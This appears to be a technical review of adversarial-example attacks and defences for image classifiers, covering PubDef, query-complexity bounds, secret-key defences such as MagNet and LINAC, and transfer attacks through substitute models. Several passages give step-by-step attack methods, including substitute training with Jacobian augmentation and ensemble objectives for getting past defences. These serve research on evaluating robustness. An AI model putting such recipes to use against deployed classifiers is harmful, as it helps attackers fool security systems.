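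In the simple version of the game, the operator trains a separate classifier against each attack strategy and chooses one at random for each input. Suppose there are two attacks, and each classifier is right 90% of the time under the attack it was trained on and 50% under the other. If the operator always used the same classifier, the attacker would choose the attack that classifier wasn't trained on, and accuracy would be 50%. Choosing between the classifiers with equal probability gives 70% under either attack. If the attacker also chooses between the attacks with equal probability, neither side can gain by changing its choice, so this is a Nash equilibrium. Sitawarin and colleagues calculated an equilibrium accuracy of 73.0% with four public models and one attack algorithm.

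In the complex version, the operator can train a single classifier against all the strategies at once. Let f be the classifier, x an image and y its correct label. Let xᵢ be the image after the attacker has perturbed it with strategy i, and πᵢ the probability that the attacker uses that strategy. Training then tries to minimise the average of

loss(f(x), y) + Σᵢ πᵢ × loss(f(xᵢ), y).

The first term rewards accuracy on ordinary images, and the sum rewards accuracy on perturbed ones. Because nobody knows an efficient way to find an equilibrium of this larger game, Sitawarin and colleagues assumed that the attacker would use every strategy equally often. The resulting classifier scored between 90.4% and 96.3% against the four attacks, compared with 73.0% for the simple game.

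Sitawarin and colleagues used an even simpler training rule for the smaller images. At each step, the program picks one public model and attack at random and trains on both ordinary images and images perturbed with that pair. The public models don't change, so the operator can compute all the perturbations in advance. Standard adversarial training has to keep computing new ones because it attacks the model being trained, which changes at each step. They estimate that 50 passes through the data take about half as long with PubDef as with standard adversarial training.

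They trained PubDef with only one attack algorithm, PGD, and a few public models of different types. For CIFAR-10 they used an ordinary model, one trained to cope with corrupted images, and two adversarially trained models, one for each measure of perturbation size. They left out the L2 model for ImageNet and for CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, because such models were hard to find.

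They tested the results with 264 combinations of 24 public models and 11 attack algorithms. The table gives the accuracy on unaltered images, then under the most damaging combination.

| Classifier | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 96.3%, then 0.0% | 81.5%, then 0.0% | 80.4%, then 0.0% |
| Best adversarially trained model | 85.3%, then 68.8% | 68.8%, then 32.8% | 63.0%, then 36.2% |
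| PubDef | 96.1%, then 88.6% | 76.2%, then 50.8% | 78.6%, then 63.0% |

On ImageNet, PubDef's accuracy under attack was 63.0% when training gave more weight to the attacks causing the most loss, and 62.3% when it weighted all attacks equally. With either weighting, PubDef lost about two percentage points of ordinary accuracy and was about 26 points more accurate under attack than the adversarially trained model.

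These figures are for an attacker who uses the same combination for every image. An attacker who tried several combinations on each one would fool the classifier on at least as many images, and the third assumption allows more than one attempt. Sitawarin and colleagues tested perturbations computed on four public models at once, but on CIFAR-10 these were less effective than the best perturbations from a single model.

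PubDef also worked well against models and algorithms that it had not trained on. Including them in the tests lowered its worst result by only 1.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.8 on CIFAR-100, though by 7.6 on ImageNet. Sitawarin and colleagues suspect that perturbations from different public models are similar enough that training on a few protects against many others. The choice of models matters more than the number. Training on all 24 raised accuracy under attack by only about one point, while leaving out the model trained on corrupted images lowered it on CIFAR-10 from 88.6% to 56.9%. An operator could therefore lose much of the protection if someone published a new type of model.

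### When PubDef's assumptions fail

An attacker who obtains PubDef's weights can use PGD to reduce its accuracy to 0%. Sitawarin and colleagues recommend PubDef only where the operator can keep the weights secret. This rules out models that run on users' devices, where attackers can extract the weights.

PubDef also does badly against repeated queries. Sitawarin and colleagues ran the Square attack, a score-based method, with 1,000 queries per image on CIFAR-10. They then repeated the test with a defence that adds random noise to each input.

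| Classifier | Unaltered images | After 1,000 queries | Unaltered images, with noise | After 1,000 queries, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 96.3% | 0.2% | 89.2% | 66.2% |
| Best adversarially trained model | 85.3% | 67.3% | 85.0% | 78.9% |
| PubDef | 96.1% | 8.8% | 88.9% | 79.8% |

Noise put PubDef slightly ahead of adversarial training under attack, but it also cut PubDef's lead on unaltered images from about 11 points to 4. Most of the protection came from the noise, which raised even the otherwise undefended model's accuracy under attack to 66.2%.

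Returning only labels wouldn't fully solve this problem. Given 1,000 queries, a label-only attack fooled PubDef on CIFAR-10 using perturbations with an average L-infinity size of 0.047, compared with 0.154 for the adversarially trained model and 0.028 for the undefended one. On ImageNet, the attack needed between 0.18 and 0.20 for all three models, so PubDef gave no advantage there.

Sitawarin and colleagues acknowledge that a well-financed attacker could train a private substitute, but they didn't test this. In the Gmail study, Nasr and colleagues trained a secret version of Magika on files they had perturbed to fool the public one, which is close to PubDef's method with a single public model. The training helped against small changes, but accuracy on ordinary files fell from 99% to 97% when they trained against 10-byte changes, and to below 90% when they trained against 15-byte changes.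 Attackers who changed more bytes than the training covered succeeded almost every time. Nasr and colleagues add that an attacker could train substitutes in the same way. PubDef loses little accuracy on images, but these results suggest it may lose more on other kinds of data.

### Query complexity

The evidence so far comes from particular attacks, and someone may invent better ones. Głuch and Urbanke (2020), in *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, looked for a minimum number of queries that any attack would need. Their attacker has unlimited computing power and knows the learning algorithm, the data distribution and the correct label of every input. Only the training sample and any random choices made during training are secret. The design is public, as Kerckhoffs's principle requires.

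The attacker may ask a two-class classifier for the labels of at most q inputs, choosing each input after seeing the earlier labels. The attacker must then, without further queries, give a perturbation rule p that maps every input x to an altered version p(x) within an L2 distance of ε. The measured risk L̂(p) from the previous section is the share of inputs that the classifier gets wrong after this change. The true adversarial risk L is the largest share that any such rule could make it get wrong, and the attacker succeeds if L̂(p) is at least L/2. The query complexity is the smallest q with which some attacker succeeds with a probability of at least 0.99 over the random choice of training sample.

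Theorem 1 gives a lower bound. Let κ be the probability of failure that the attacker will accept, which is 0.01 in the definition above. For any fixed rule p, there is some probability that it would succeed against a newly trained classifier. Let P* be the highest such probability for any rule. Then

q ≥ log₂( (1 − κ) / P* ).

The proof counts the rules the attacker can end up with. The attacker's plan is a tree that branches in two at each question, according to the answer. After q questions, the tree has at most 2^q endpoints, and the attacker writes down one rule at each. Each rule succeeds against at most a share P* of the possible classifiers, so together the rules succeed against at most a share 2^q × P*. The attacker needs to succeed against a share of at least 1 − κ, so 2^q must be at least (1 − κ)/P*. Głuch and Urbanke write the last step in terms of entropy, a measure of how many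 yes-or-no answers it takes to identify something unknown, and reach the same bound.

Suppose every rule works on at most 1 in 1,024 of the possible classifiers, which are all equally likely. An attacker who asks nine questions can end up with at most 512 different rules, which cover at most half of the classifiers. To succeed 99% of the time, the attacker needs at least 0.99 × 1,024, or about 1,014, rules. Ten questions allow 1,024 rules, so the attacker needs at least ten questions. The true minimum may be higher, because there may be no set of ten questions that achieves this.

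The count depends on each answer having only two possible values. If the service returned a score with 1,024 possible values, a single query could in principle distinguish between all the classifiers in this example. The theorem therefore supports hiding scores as well as weights.

### Bounds for two kinds of classifier

A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each input the label of the closest training example. Głuch and Urbanke studied one on an artificial task where the two classes lie on parallel line segments and perturbations can be up to a tenth of the gap between them. They proved that the number of queries an attacker needs grows at least in proportion to m, the size of the training sample. The bound applies to an attacker who must reach a fixed share of the greatest possible damage. That share depends on the gap and need not be one half. Each part of the decision boundary depends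 only on nearby training examples, so an attacker learns almost nothing from a query about the boundary far away.

A straight boundary gives much less protection. For example, a two-number classifier with score s = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 10 labels (3, 2) as A and (0, 0) as B. The midpoint, (1.5, 1), scores −1.5, so an attacker who queries it gets the label B and learns that the boundary crosses the segment between it and (3, 2). Each further query halves the interval, and 20 queries locate the crossing to within a few millionths. Repeating the search along another line gives a second point, and the boundary is the line through both. The attacker needs about 40 labels, however many examples the operator trained on.

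Głuch and Urbanke also studied quadratic networks, which have one hidden layer that squares its values. The networks had to tell apart points on two concentric spheres in d dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3. In earlier experiments with 500 dimensions, one such network had an estimated ordinary error of about 10⁻²⁰, yet perturbations of size 0.18 could make it err on about half of all inputs. For perturbations of a size proportional to 1/√d, Głuch and Urbanke proved a lower bound on the number of queries an attacker needs, which grows in proportion to d. The proof covers only a simplified model in which all the errors lie in a single cap-shaped region at a random position. They conjecture that a real quadratic network would be at least as hard to attack. Its boundary is an ellipsoid, which takes about d² numbers to describe, so they expect about that many queries to be enough.

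### Why the bounds do not carry over to deployed models

The bound in Theorem 1 is large only if no single perturbation rule works on many of the classifiers that training could have produced. Transfer attacks suggest that such rules often exist for real networks. If one rule succeeded against half of all retrained classifiers, the bound would be log₂(0.99/0.5), or one query. If it succeeded against 99% of them, the bound would be zero. In the Gmail experiments, an attacker with the real weights succeeded on 90% of files, so half of the possible damage is about 45%. The attacker with one substitute reached only 35%, but attackers with many substitutes came close to 90% without first querying the secret model.

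Another of Głuch and Urbanke's theorems ties the bound to ordinary accuracy. In it, δ is the classifier's ordinary error rate and η is its true adversarial risk. If every input within the attacker's reach has at most a C × δ probability of being misclassified by a newly trained classifier, the attacker needs at least log₂(η/(3Cδ)) queries. With η = 0.5, C = 1 and δ = 0.001, this comes to eight. At an error rate of 20%, roughly that of the undefended ImageNet model, the bound would be one query even if every image had an error within the budget. The theorem covers only two classes, so the ImageNet figure is an illustration, but it shows how quickly the guarantee shrinks at realistic error rates. Transfer attacks weaken the bound further because they find inputs that most retrained models get wrong, which makes C large.

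An operator can add randomness to make the boundary less predictable. Głuch and Urbanke describe a general method that at most doubles the ordinary error rate and guarantees a query complexity proportional to (class separation)/(√d × perturbation size). For inputs of 10,000 numbers, √d is 100, so, ignoring an unknown constant, the method would guarantee even ten queries only for perturbations smaller than a thousandth of the distance between the classes.

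The definition also requires more of the attacker than many real attacks do. Głuch and Urbanke's attacker must produce a rule that does half of the greatest possible damage across all inputs, and cannot query the classifier again while using it. A spammer, for example, needs to get only one message through and can use every query on that message.

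## The case for hiding only a secret key

Some researchers would publish a classifier's architecture and its defence and hide only a short key that changes how the system processes each input. Outsiders could then test the design, and the operator could replace the key if it leaked. Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy argue in *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (2018) that every secure algorithm needs some secret. In their view, most earlier defences failed because the attacker knew everything the defender knew, or could easily learn it.

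### Cipher keys and classifier keys

A classifier's key differs from a cipher's. Decrypting a message with a cipher key that is wrong by even one bit gives gibberish, so an attacker who tries a key learns only whether it was right. In *MagNet*, Meng and Chen (2017) modelled a defence on ciphers, and they state the condition on which the comparison depends: many keys protect a cipher only if no attack is better than trying them all.

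A classifier has to label ordinary images correctly whatever its key is. If two copies with different keys are each 95% accurate, they must agree on at least 90% of images. Each copy must also treat similar images similarly, because two photographs of the same cat are never identical. One copy's answers therefore reveal a lot about another's. Someone attacking a classifier also only wants a wrong label, whereas someone attacking a cipher wants the message or the key.

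A key may matter little, as the two-number classifier with score 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 10 shows. Suppose the key determines whether the system swaps the two numbers before scoring them. If it does, training gives the weights 4 and 3 instead of 3 and 4, and every input keeps its label. An attacker steals these weights but wrongly guesses that there is no swap. For the input (3, 2), the attacker calculates a score of 4 × 3 + 3 × 2 − 10 = 8 and changes the input by −(8/25) × (4, 3) = (−1.28, −0.96). The real score at the new point, (1.72, 1.04), is −0.68, so the label changes from A to B. The wrong guess only increases the size of the perturbation from 1.4 to 1.6.

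In a network with thousands of inputs, a wrong key can make the calculated gradient far less useful than it is here, and keyed defences rely on this.

### MagNet's random choice of autoencoders

MagNet protects an image classifier with autoencoders, which are networks trained to reproduce their input from a simplified version of it. An autoencoder that has seen only ordinary images tends to reproduce those well and to remove small perturbations. MagNet processes each image in two steps:

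1. Detectors reject the image if an autoencoder reproduces it badly. Some detectors also compare the classifier's scores for the image and for its reproduction.
2. If the image passes, another autoencoder, called the reformer, reproduces it, and the classifier labels the result.

Accuracy fell to 0% when an attacker who knew the reformer's weights attacked it and the classifier as a single network. Meng and Chen therefore trained eight autoencoders, with a penalty for resembling one another, and chose one at random as the reformer during testing. The attacker knows the classifier and the training method, but not the autoencoders' weights or which one MagNet will use. The random choice acts like a key with eight possible values, or three bits.

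On CIFAR-10, accuracy was about 0% when MagNet used the same autoencoder the attacker had used to compute the perturbation, and above 90% when it used a different one. When MagNet chose one of the eight autoencoders at random, accuracy was about 81%. That is roughly seven-eighths of 92.5%, as one would expect if each perturbation worked on only one autoencoder.

Each perturbation in this test targeted a single autoencoder, which made the test easier for the defence to pass. Meng and Chen assumed that such perturbations would rarely work on the others and acknowledged that their good results might be due to weak attacks.

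Six months later, Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, got past MagNet by targeting many autoencoders at once. They trained 32 of their own, while the defender used 16 others. For an image x and a chosen wrong label, they looked for the altered image x′ that minimised

‖x′ − x‖² + c × Σⱼ (classifier loss with reformer j) + d × Σⱼ (loss from detector j).

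The squared distance keeps the perturbation small. The classifier loss falls as the chosen label's score for reformer j's output overtakes the other labels' scores, and the detector loss reaches zero when detector j accepts the image. The constants c and d balance these aims. Carlini and Wagner set their own detectors to reject 1% of ordinary images, compared with 0.1% for the defender's, so that an image that passed theirs was likely to pass the defender's too.

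The attack succeeded on 99% of images from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and on 100% from CIFAR-10. With MagNet in place, the average L2 size of the perturbation rose from 1.64 to 2.25 on MNIST and from 0.30 to 0.45 on CIFAR-10. The attackers had the classifier's weights but not those of the defender's autoencoders. A perturbation that fools 32 autoencoders at once must exploit something they share, and other autoencoders trained the same way are likely to share it too.

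### Scrambled images

Taran and colleagues used a fixed, secret rearrangement of the pixels as their key. They trained a network on rearranged images, and the system rearranges each new image in the same way before classifying it. An image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784! possible arrangements, or about 10^1930. The attacker knows the architecture and training data and sees the returned labels, but cannot see the rearranged images. On MNIST, gradient attacks caused an ordinary classifier to misclassify 92% to 100% of images and the keyed one to misclassify 9% to 18%.

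Rearranging pixels changes neither the L2 nor the L-infinity size of a perturbation. If a small change fools the network on a rearranged image, someone with the key can reverse the arrangement and get an equally small change to the original. Any protection therefore comes from the difficulty of finding the perturbation without the key.

Rearranging the whole image also destroys the local patterns that image classifiers rely on. In tests by AprilPyone and Kiya (2020), in *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense*, it reduced ordinary accuracy to 65% on CIFAR-10 and 10% on ImageNet. They scrambled small blocks instead:

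1. The system divides the image into blocks of 4 by 4 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so a block contains 48 numbers.
2. It applies the same secret change to the 48 numbers in every block.
3. It puts the blocks back in their original places and gives the result to a network trained on images scrambled in the same way.

AprilPyone and Kiya tried three kinds of change. Pixel shuffling reorders the 48 numbers, so there are 48! possible keys. Bit flipping uses the key to choose half of the numbers and subtracts each of them from 255. FFX encryption chooses half in the same way but replaces them with values from an encrypted lookup table. It also uses a password, but AprilPyone and Kiya say the attacker can assume any password, so they count the same number of keys as for bit flipping.

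With FFX encryption, the keyed network had a reported accuracy of 92.3% on unaltered CIFAR-10 images and 91.5% under PGD with an L-infinity budget of 8 brightness levels. An adversarially trained model scored 83.8% and 46.4%. The attacker in these tests had the keyed network's weights but had to guess the key. The table shows how often several attacks succeeded.

| Transformation | Possible keys | One guessed key | Average over 30 guessed keys | Substitute trained with another key | Key improved by swaps |
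|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel shuffling | 1.2 × 10^61 | 3.3% | 1.7% | 5.1% | 3.7% |
| Bit flipping | 3.2 × 10^13 | 4.6% | 1.6% | 1.5% | 77.8% |
| FFX encryption | 3.2 × 10^13 | 2.0% | 5.2% | 6.4% | 3.3% |

Averaging over guessed keys failed here, although Carlini and Wagner had beaten MagNet with a similar method. It probably failed because the attacker ran one stolen network with 30 wrong keys, and the network classifies badly when the key is wrong. Carlini and Wagner, by contrast, had 32 autoencoders that all worked.

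The attack in the last column starts from a random key and swaps two of its 48 entries at a time, keeping a swap if it makes the stolen network more accurate on a batch of images. There are 1,128 possible pairs, so ten rounds take at most 11,280 trials, while there are 32 trillion possible keys. The search worked against bit flipping because a partly correct key gave partly correct answers, which would not happen with a good cipher. FFX encryption has the same number of keys but resisted the search, so the number of keys is a poor guide to how hard it is to find the right one.

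### Attacks that don't need the key

AprilPyone and Kiya assumed the attacker never sees the model's answers under the correct key. Even their black-box attacker queried the network with a guessed key. But a working service applies the correct key to every image it receives, so anyone who can query it sees its answers under that key.

A month later, AprilPyone and Kiya (2020), in *Ensemble of Models Trained by Key-based Transformed Images for Adversarially Robust Defense*, dropped the assumption. SPSA's success rate against pixel shuffling rose from 3.0% to 99.7%. That of NATTACK, another score-based attack, rose from 0.2% to 99.9%, even though it ran for 100 rounds instead of 500. The Square attack succeeded 98.9% of the time with 2,000 queries. All three attacks also succeeded at least 98.8% of the time against Taran and colleagues' scheme.

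Scrambling is one of the steps between the image and the scores, and a score-based attacker doesn't need to know how any of those steps work.

AprilPyone and Kiya then combined nine models with different keys. Users see the scores of only one model, but the final label is a majority vote of all nine. This reduced SPSA's success rate to 8.9% and the other two attacks' to below 2%. The scores lead the attacker towards images that fool the visible model, while the label depends mostly on the other eight. This works only if the visible model is unlike the rest. The visible model used blocks of 16 by 16 pixels and the others used 2 by 2. When all nine used 2 by 2, SPSA succeeded 58% of the time. A label-only attack would ignore the misleading scores, but AprilPyone and Kiya did not test one.

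Iijima, Shiota and Kiya (2024), in *A Random Ensemble of Encrypted Vision Transformers for Adversarially Robust Defense*, tested how much extra keys help. They used vision transformers, networks that process an image in square patches, and shuffled the 768 numbers in each patch. A single keyed model was 93.8% accurate on CIFAR-10 under a gradient attack made without the key, but 0.4% accurate under the Square attack. Averaging the outputs of four models with different keys raised accuracy under the Square attack to only 1.5%. Averaging the outputs of three or four of those models, chosen at random for each query, raised it to 76.5%.

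Nearly all of this gain came from the random choice. With four models, there are only five possible selections, and an attacker could resend an image several times and average the noisy answers. Iijima and colleagues also report higher accuracy than the best models on RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers. However, RobustBench's gradient attacks use the complete model, while those on the keyed models were run without the key.

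*Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Multiple Encrypted Patch Embeddings* (2023) also acknowledges that carefully designed attacks can bypass the earlier keyed defence. It adds a random choice among several secret components.

### A secret seed

*Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Implicit Neural Representations* (Rusu, Calian and colleagues, 2022) introduces LINAC, a keyed defence that changes images more thoroughly. For each image, LINAC trains a small network to predict a pixel's colour from its coordinates. A random-number generator with a secret 64-bit seed sets the network's initial weights and the order in which it trains on the pixels. After ten passes over the image, LINAC gives the classifier the small network's intermediate values at each pixel instead of the colours. Transforming an image this way takes about as much computation as running a large image classifier.

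The attacker knows everything except the seed, including the classifier's weights, and there are 2^64 (about 1.8 × 10^19) possible seeds. Rusu and colleagues tried 100,000 random seeds. The classifier's accuracy averaged about 30% and reached 57% with the best of these, compared with 93% with the correct seed. Guessing among ten classes would give 10%, so even a wrong seed preserves some information.

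That information helped the attacker little. Rusu and colleagues trained ten substitute models with the most promising wrong seeds, and the perturbations computed on them still left the defended classifier 76% accurate at an L-infinity budget of 8 brightness levels. The seed therefore affects which perturbations work, which is the best evidence among these designs that a key can make a real difference. Perturbations computed together on 23 varied substitutes of other kinds were more effective, reducing accuracy to 37%.

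Rusu and colleagues also found a way to attack the classifier without imitating the secret transformation:

1. Keep the classifier's known weights fixed.
2. Train a new network to turn ordinary images into inputs that the classifier labels correctly.
3. Calculate gradients through the new network and the classifier together, and use them to compute perturbations.
4. Send the altered images to the defended system.

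The classifier was 95% accurate with this bypass network, slightly better than with LINAC itself. The attack reduced LINAC's accuracy to 35% under the L-infinity budget and 61% under an L2 budget of 0.5. It reduced accuracy to 0% against AprilPyone and Kiya's pixel shuffling.

Taran and colleagues expected that training a bypass would require seeing the rearranged images. Rusu and colleagues didn't need to see the transformed images, but they did need the classifier's weights. An operator can stop this version of the attack by hiding the weights, but then the key is no longer the only secret. With nothing hidden, the adversarially trained model that Uesato and colleagues tested kept 47% accuracy under the same L-infinity budget, although such models are less accurate than LINAC on unaltered images. Rusu and colleagues do not claim that their classifier is robust. Their attacker could not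 query the system under the correct seed, so the results do not cover attacks like those that defeated pixel shuffling.

### Why a large key space need not help

Let f_k be the classifier with key k, x an image with correct label y, and δ a perturbation. The share of keys under which δ works is

q(δ) = (number of keys k for which f_k(x + δ) ≠ y) / (number of possible keys).

If the operator chose the key at random, an attacker who sends x + δ without knowing the key succeeds with probability q(δ), the share of keys for which δ fools the model. The number of keys matters only if it changes this share. If a perturbation fools the model under 90% of the keys, the attacker has a 90% chance of success whether there are 1,000 keys or 2^64. The attacker doesn't need to find the key, so it doesn't matter that trying all 2^64 at a billion a second would take nearly 600 years.

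Replacing the key wouldn't help much either, since the same perturbation would work under 90% of the replacement keys. If it failed, the attacker could try another perturbation that also works under 90% of keys. If their failures are independent, both would fail under only 1% of keys.

An attacker can look for such a perturbation by choosing m keys, training a model with each, and making the average loss as large as possible:

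(1/m) × Σₖ loss(f_k(x + δ), y).

Carlini and Wagner did much the same with their 32 autoencoders. Defenders can also use this method to estimate q(δ), by testing the perturbation on models whose keys were not used to compute it. The estimate is a better measure of their protection than the length of the key.

Kaul, Babar and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Adversarial Detection*, propose a detector with a very large key space. It rounds each pixel value to a neighbouring prime, and a secret bit determines the direction. With a scaling factor of 100, for example, 0.38 becomes 0.37 or 0.41. The detector then compares the image's position among known images before and after rounding, using a network's internal features for the unrounded version. A mismatch suggests a perturbation. Kaul and colleagues prove under certain assumptions that perturbed images produce larger mismatches, and they report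 strong results against attacks that account for the detector.

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so this design has 2^3072 possible keys. But on a scale of 10,000, neighbouring primes are at most 36 apart, so changing a secret bit changes a pixel value by at most 0.0036, which is less than one brightness level out of 255. Even an attacker who guessed every bit wrong would know the rounded image almost exactly. If the detector works at this scale, it is probably because of the comparison it makes, not the secrecy of the bits.

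A key would protect a classifier best if each perturbation rule worked under only one key. With 2^64 equally likely keys, the theorem by Głuch and Urbanke would then guarantee that an attacker needs at least 64 labels. The guarantee is small because it has to hold even against an attacker with unlimited computing power. Practical ciphers are also weak against such an attacker, but they are secure because nobody knows a fast enough way to find the key. Rusu and colleagues cite a theoretical argument by Garg and colleagues that computational difficulty could protect classifiers too, but say that building such a classifier for images remains an open problem.

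Cryptography can also help the attacker. In *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues (2024) use encryption that allows calculations on encrypted data to construct an artificial learning task. In this task, an attacker can produce inputs that look ordinary but fool every defender with a given amount of computing power, so adding a secret key to the classifier would not help. They also prove that tasks that are simpler in a precise mathematical sense always allow a defence that can detect the attack.

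### Different keys for different devices

Keys may still help limit how far an attack spreads. If every phone or car runs the same classifier, one perturbation can work on all of them. Taran and colleagues suggest giving each self-driving car its own key, but this means training a separate network for every car. *Sitatapatra* (2019), which builds keys into the network to stop perturbations from transferring, considers individual keys impractical for cheap mass-market devices. It suggests training several dozen families of devices with different keys, as some pay-TV smartcard makers have done. An attacker who beat one family would have to start again with the next if the perturbations did not work across keys.

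## Whether attacks built on another model work on the hidden one

Transfer attacks get round secret weights, scores and keys, but only if the substitute and the hidden model make the same mistakes.

### Why perturbations transfer

For the two-number classifier with score 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 10, the shortest perturbation that takes (3, 2) to the boundary has length 1.4 and points directly against the gradient. An attacker who moves against the gradient of a linear substitute instead has to move 1.4/cos θ, where θ is the angle between the two gradients. If the substitute uses only x₁, so that its gradient is (1, 0), the cosine is 3/5 and the attacker has to lower x₁ by 1.4/0.6, or about 2.33, to reach the boundary.

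A perturbation in the wrong direction has to be much larger to fool a classifier when the input has thousands of numbers. The cosine between two unrelated directions in d dimensions is typically about 1/√d, which is 0.018 for the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image. A perturbation based on an unrelated gradient would have to be about 55 times as long as the shortest one that works. Small perturbations can therefore transfer only if separately trained models have related gradients.

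Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *RobustBlack*, list the main explanations of why an attack built on one model can work on another. Models trained on the same task develop similar decision boundaries, and their gradients point in similar directions. The regions of altered images that fool each model partly overlap. Models also learn the same features, including patterns that people cannot see but that correlate with a label in the training data. If such a pattern correlates with "dog", adding it to a picture of a cat can mislead every model that learned it.

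In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) tested whether networks that read handwritten digits have related gradients. They compared only the signs, because a simple attack with an L-infinity budget moves every pixel up or down by the full budget, depending on the sign of its gradient. If all pixels matter equally and the two models agree on the sign for a share p of them, the perturbation has 2p − 1 times its full effect. Agreement on 60% of pixels therefore gives a fifth of the effect, and agreement on half gives none.

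Papernot and colleagues used a chi-square test to check whether the signs of a substitute's gradients are related to those of the hidden model's. Independent signs would score about 729. Random signs scored 596, while pairs of a substitute and the hidden model scored between 61,403 and 88,813. The models agreed most often on the pixels that matter for recognising each digit. The scores show that the gradients are related, but they don't predict how well an attack will work, since the substitute with the lowest score produced the perturbations that transferred best.

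### Training a substitute on the hidden model's answers

An attacker without a suitable model can train one by querying the hidden model. The method that Papernot and colleagues introduced needs only labels:

1. The attacker collects a few typical inputs, such as ten images of each digit.
2. The attacker chooses an architecture that suits the task.
3. The hidden model labels the inputs.
4. The attacker trains the substitute on those labels.
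5. For every input x in the set, the attacker adds a new input, x + λ × sign(g), where g is the gradient of the substitute's score for the label that the hidden model gave x. The step size λ is 0.1 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1.
6. The attacker repeats steps 3 to 5 with the larger set.

Papernot and colleagues call step 5 Jacobian-based augmentation, after the Jacobian, the table of gradients for all the classes. It moves each input in a direction that changes the substitute's score quickly, because labels there should reveal the most about the hidden model's boundary. When they queried the hidden model on random noise instead, the substitute failed to learn.

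The set doubles in every round, so 100 starting images become 6,400 after six rounds. To save queries, Papernot and colleagues later extended only a random selection of inputs in each round. Ten rounds then took 3,600 queries instead of 102,400.

They attacked classifiers on three commercial services that trained a model automatically from uploaded data. They uploaded the MNIST digits themselves but could not see or choose the weights, and the attack used only the labels the classifiers returned. They computed perturbations with the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step of the full budget along the signs of the gradient.

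On MetaMind, a substitute that started from 150 MNIST digits produced perturbed digits that the hidden model misclassified 84.24% of the time. Another substitute started from 100 digits that the researchers drew on a laptop trackpad. It classified only 67% of ordinary test digits correctly, but the hidden model still misclassified 78.72% of the perturbed digits it produced. An attacker can therefore succeed with an inaccurate substitute, which makes this attack easier than copying a model for its own sake. With 800 queries and a simple linear substitute, the misclassification rates were 96.19% on Amazon's service and 88.94% on Google's.

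These results were evidence that hiding a model was not enough to protect it, but the attacker's task was easy. The budget of 0.3 lets every pixel change by up to about 77 brightness levels out of 255, almost ten times the 8 levels common in later tests. Amazon's model was also linear, and straight boundaries are the easiest to reconstruct from labels. Against a traffic-sign network that the researchers trained themselves, the same budget gave rates of 64% to 69%.

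### Hard to imitate or hard to fool

Papernot and colleagues also tried the attack on adversarially trained digit classifiers. The table shows how often perturbations fooled the hidden model when computed on that model, with full access, and when computed on a substitute.

| Budget in training | Budget in the attack | Computed on the hidden model | Computed on a substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.3 | 10.12% | 38.54% |
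| 0.15 | 0.4 | 43.29% | 71.25% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.91% | 1.31% |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 29.56% | 10.30% |

After adversarial training with a perturbation budget of 0.15, the substitute attack still fooled the model up to 71.25% of the time. Attackers with full access to the model did worse than those using the substitute, which is a sign of gradient masking. Training with a budget of 0.3 almost completely stopped attacks of that size. Papernot and colleagues concluded that training a model to resist larger changes gives real protection, while training it to resist tiny ones only masks the gradient.

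They found the same masking in defensive distillation, a training method that shrinks the gradients around the training images. A one-step attack with full access to the model failed, but the attack through a substitute worked at every setting they tried, because the substitute learned the model's decision boundary without the small gradients.

These results are dated, and 71.25% is not a good estimate for a current defence. The attack took one step, the adversarial training used the same one-step attack, and the attacker's budget was at least twice the training budget in the cases where the weaker model failed.

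The experiments show that a transfer attack can fail either because the hidden model has few errors within the budget or because the substitute is too unlike it for the attack to find them. In Uesato and colleagues' terms, either the true risk L is small or the model is obscured to this attack. A model that is only hard to imitate loses its protection when someone builds a better substitute.

*Stochastic Substitute Training* (2018) compares two attacks on a CIFAR-10 model with thermometer encoding and adversarial training. The label-only method from 2016 fooled the model 1% of the time with perturbations of L2 size 1.73. It reached 69% only at size 13.12, when people could no longer recognise the pictures. The paper's new method, which trained substitutes on the model's raw scores for many noisy copies of the images under attack, fooled the model on all 100 test images with an average L2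 size of 2.79.

The errors already existed, but the labels gave too little information to find them. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the new method also checked its perturbations against the hidden model as it went. Its average perturbation also exceeds an L2 size of 1.74, the most that a budget of 8 brightness levels permits. Still, the difference was similar for SafetyNet, a defence that tries to detect altered images. The older method never got past it, while the newer one did so on 98% of the digits tested.

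### Nine defences

Mahmood, Gurevin and colleagues (2021), in *Beware the Black-Box*, used the 2016 method to test nine defences published since 2018. Their strongest attacker had the whole training set, relabelled it with the hidden model's outputs, and ran four rounds of augmentation. They computed perturbations on the resulting substitute with six methods. The L-infinity limit allowed each pixel to change by up to about 13 brightness levels for CIFAR-10 and 26 for Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing.

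They measured the gain from each defence as its accuracy under attack minus that of an undefended network under the same attack. On each dataset, seven of the nine defences gained less than 25 percentage points against every method. Three did better on at least one dataset:

- Buffer Zones passes the image to several networks, each with its own secret transformation, and rejects the image unless they all agree. With eight networks it gained 66.7 points on CIFAR-10 against the method that had done most damage to the undefended network, but lost 17 points of ordinary accuracy.
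- The Odds are Odd adds noise to copies of the image and rejects it if the scores change in a suspicious way. It gained 31.9 points on CIFAR-10 against the same method, but little on Fashion-MNIST.
- Barrage of Random Transforms applies a random series of changes, such as swirling and compression, before classification. It gained more than 25 points on Fashion-MNIST, and its version with six changes lost 15 points of ordinary accuracy.

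K-Winners-Take-All, one of the failed defences, shows why masking gradients didn't help. It replaces the function that each unit in the network applies, which makes the gradients useless to an attacker with full access. It did about as well as no defence, or slightly worse. Mahmood and colleagues point out that the altered network labels ordinary images almost exactly as the original does, so there is little reason to expect it to be harder to attack from outside.

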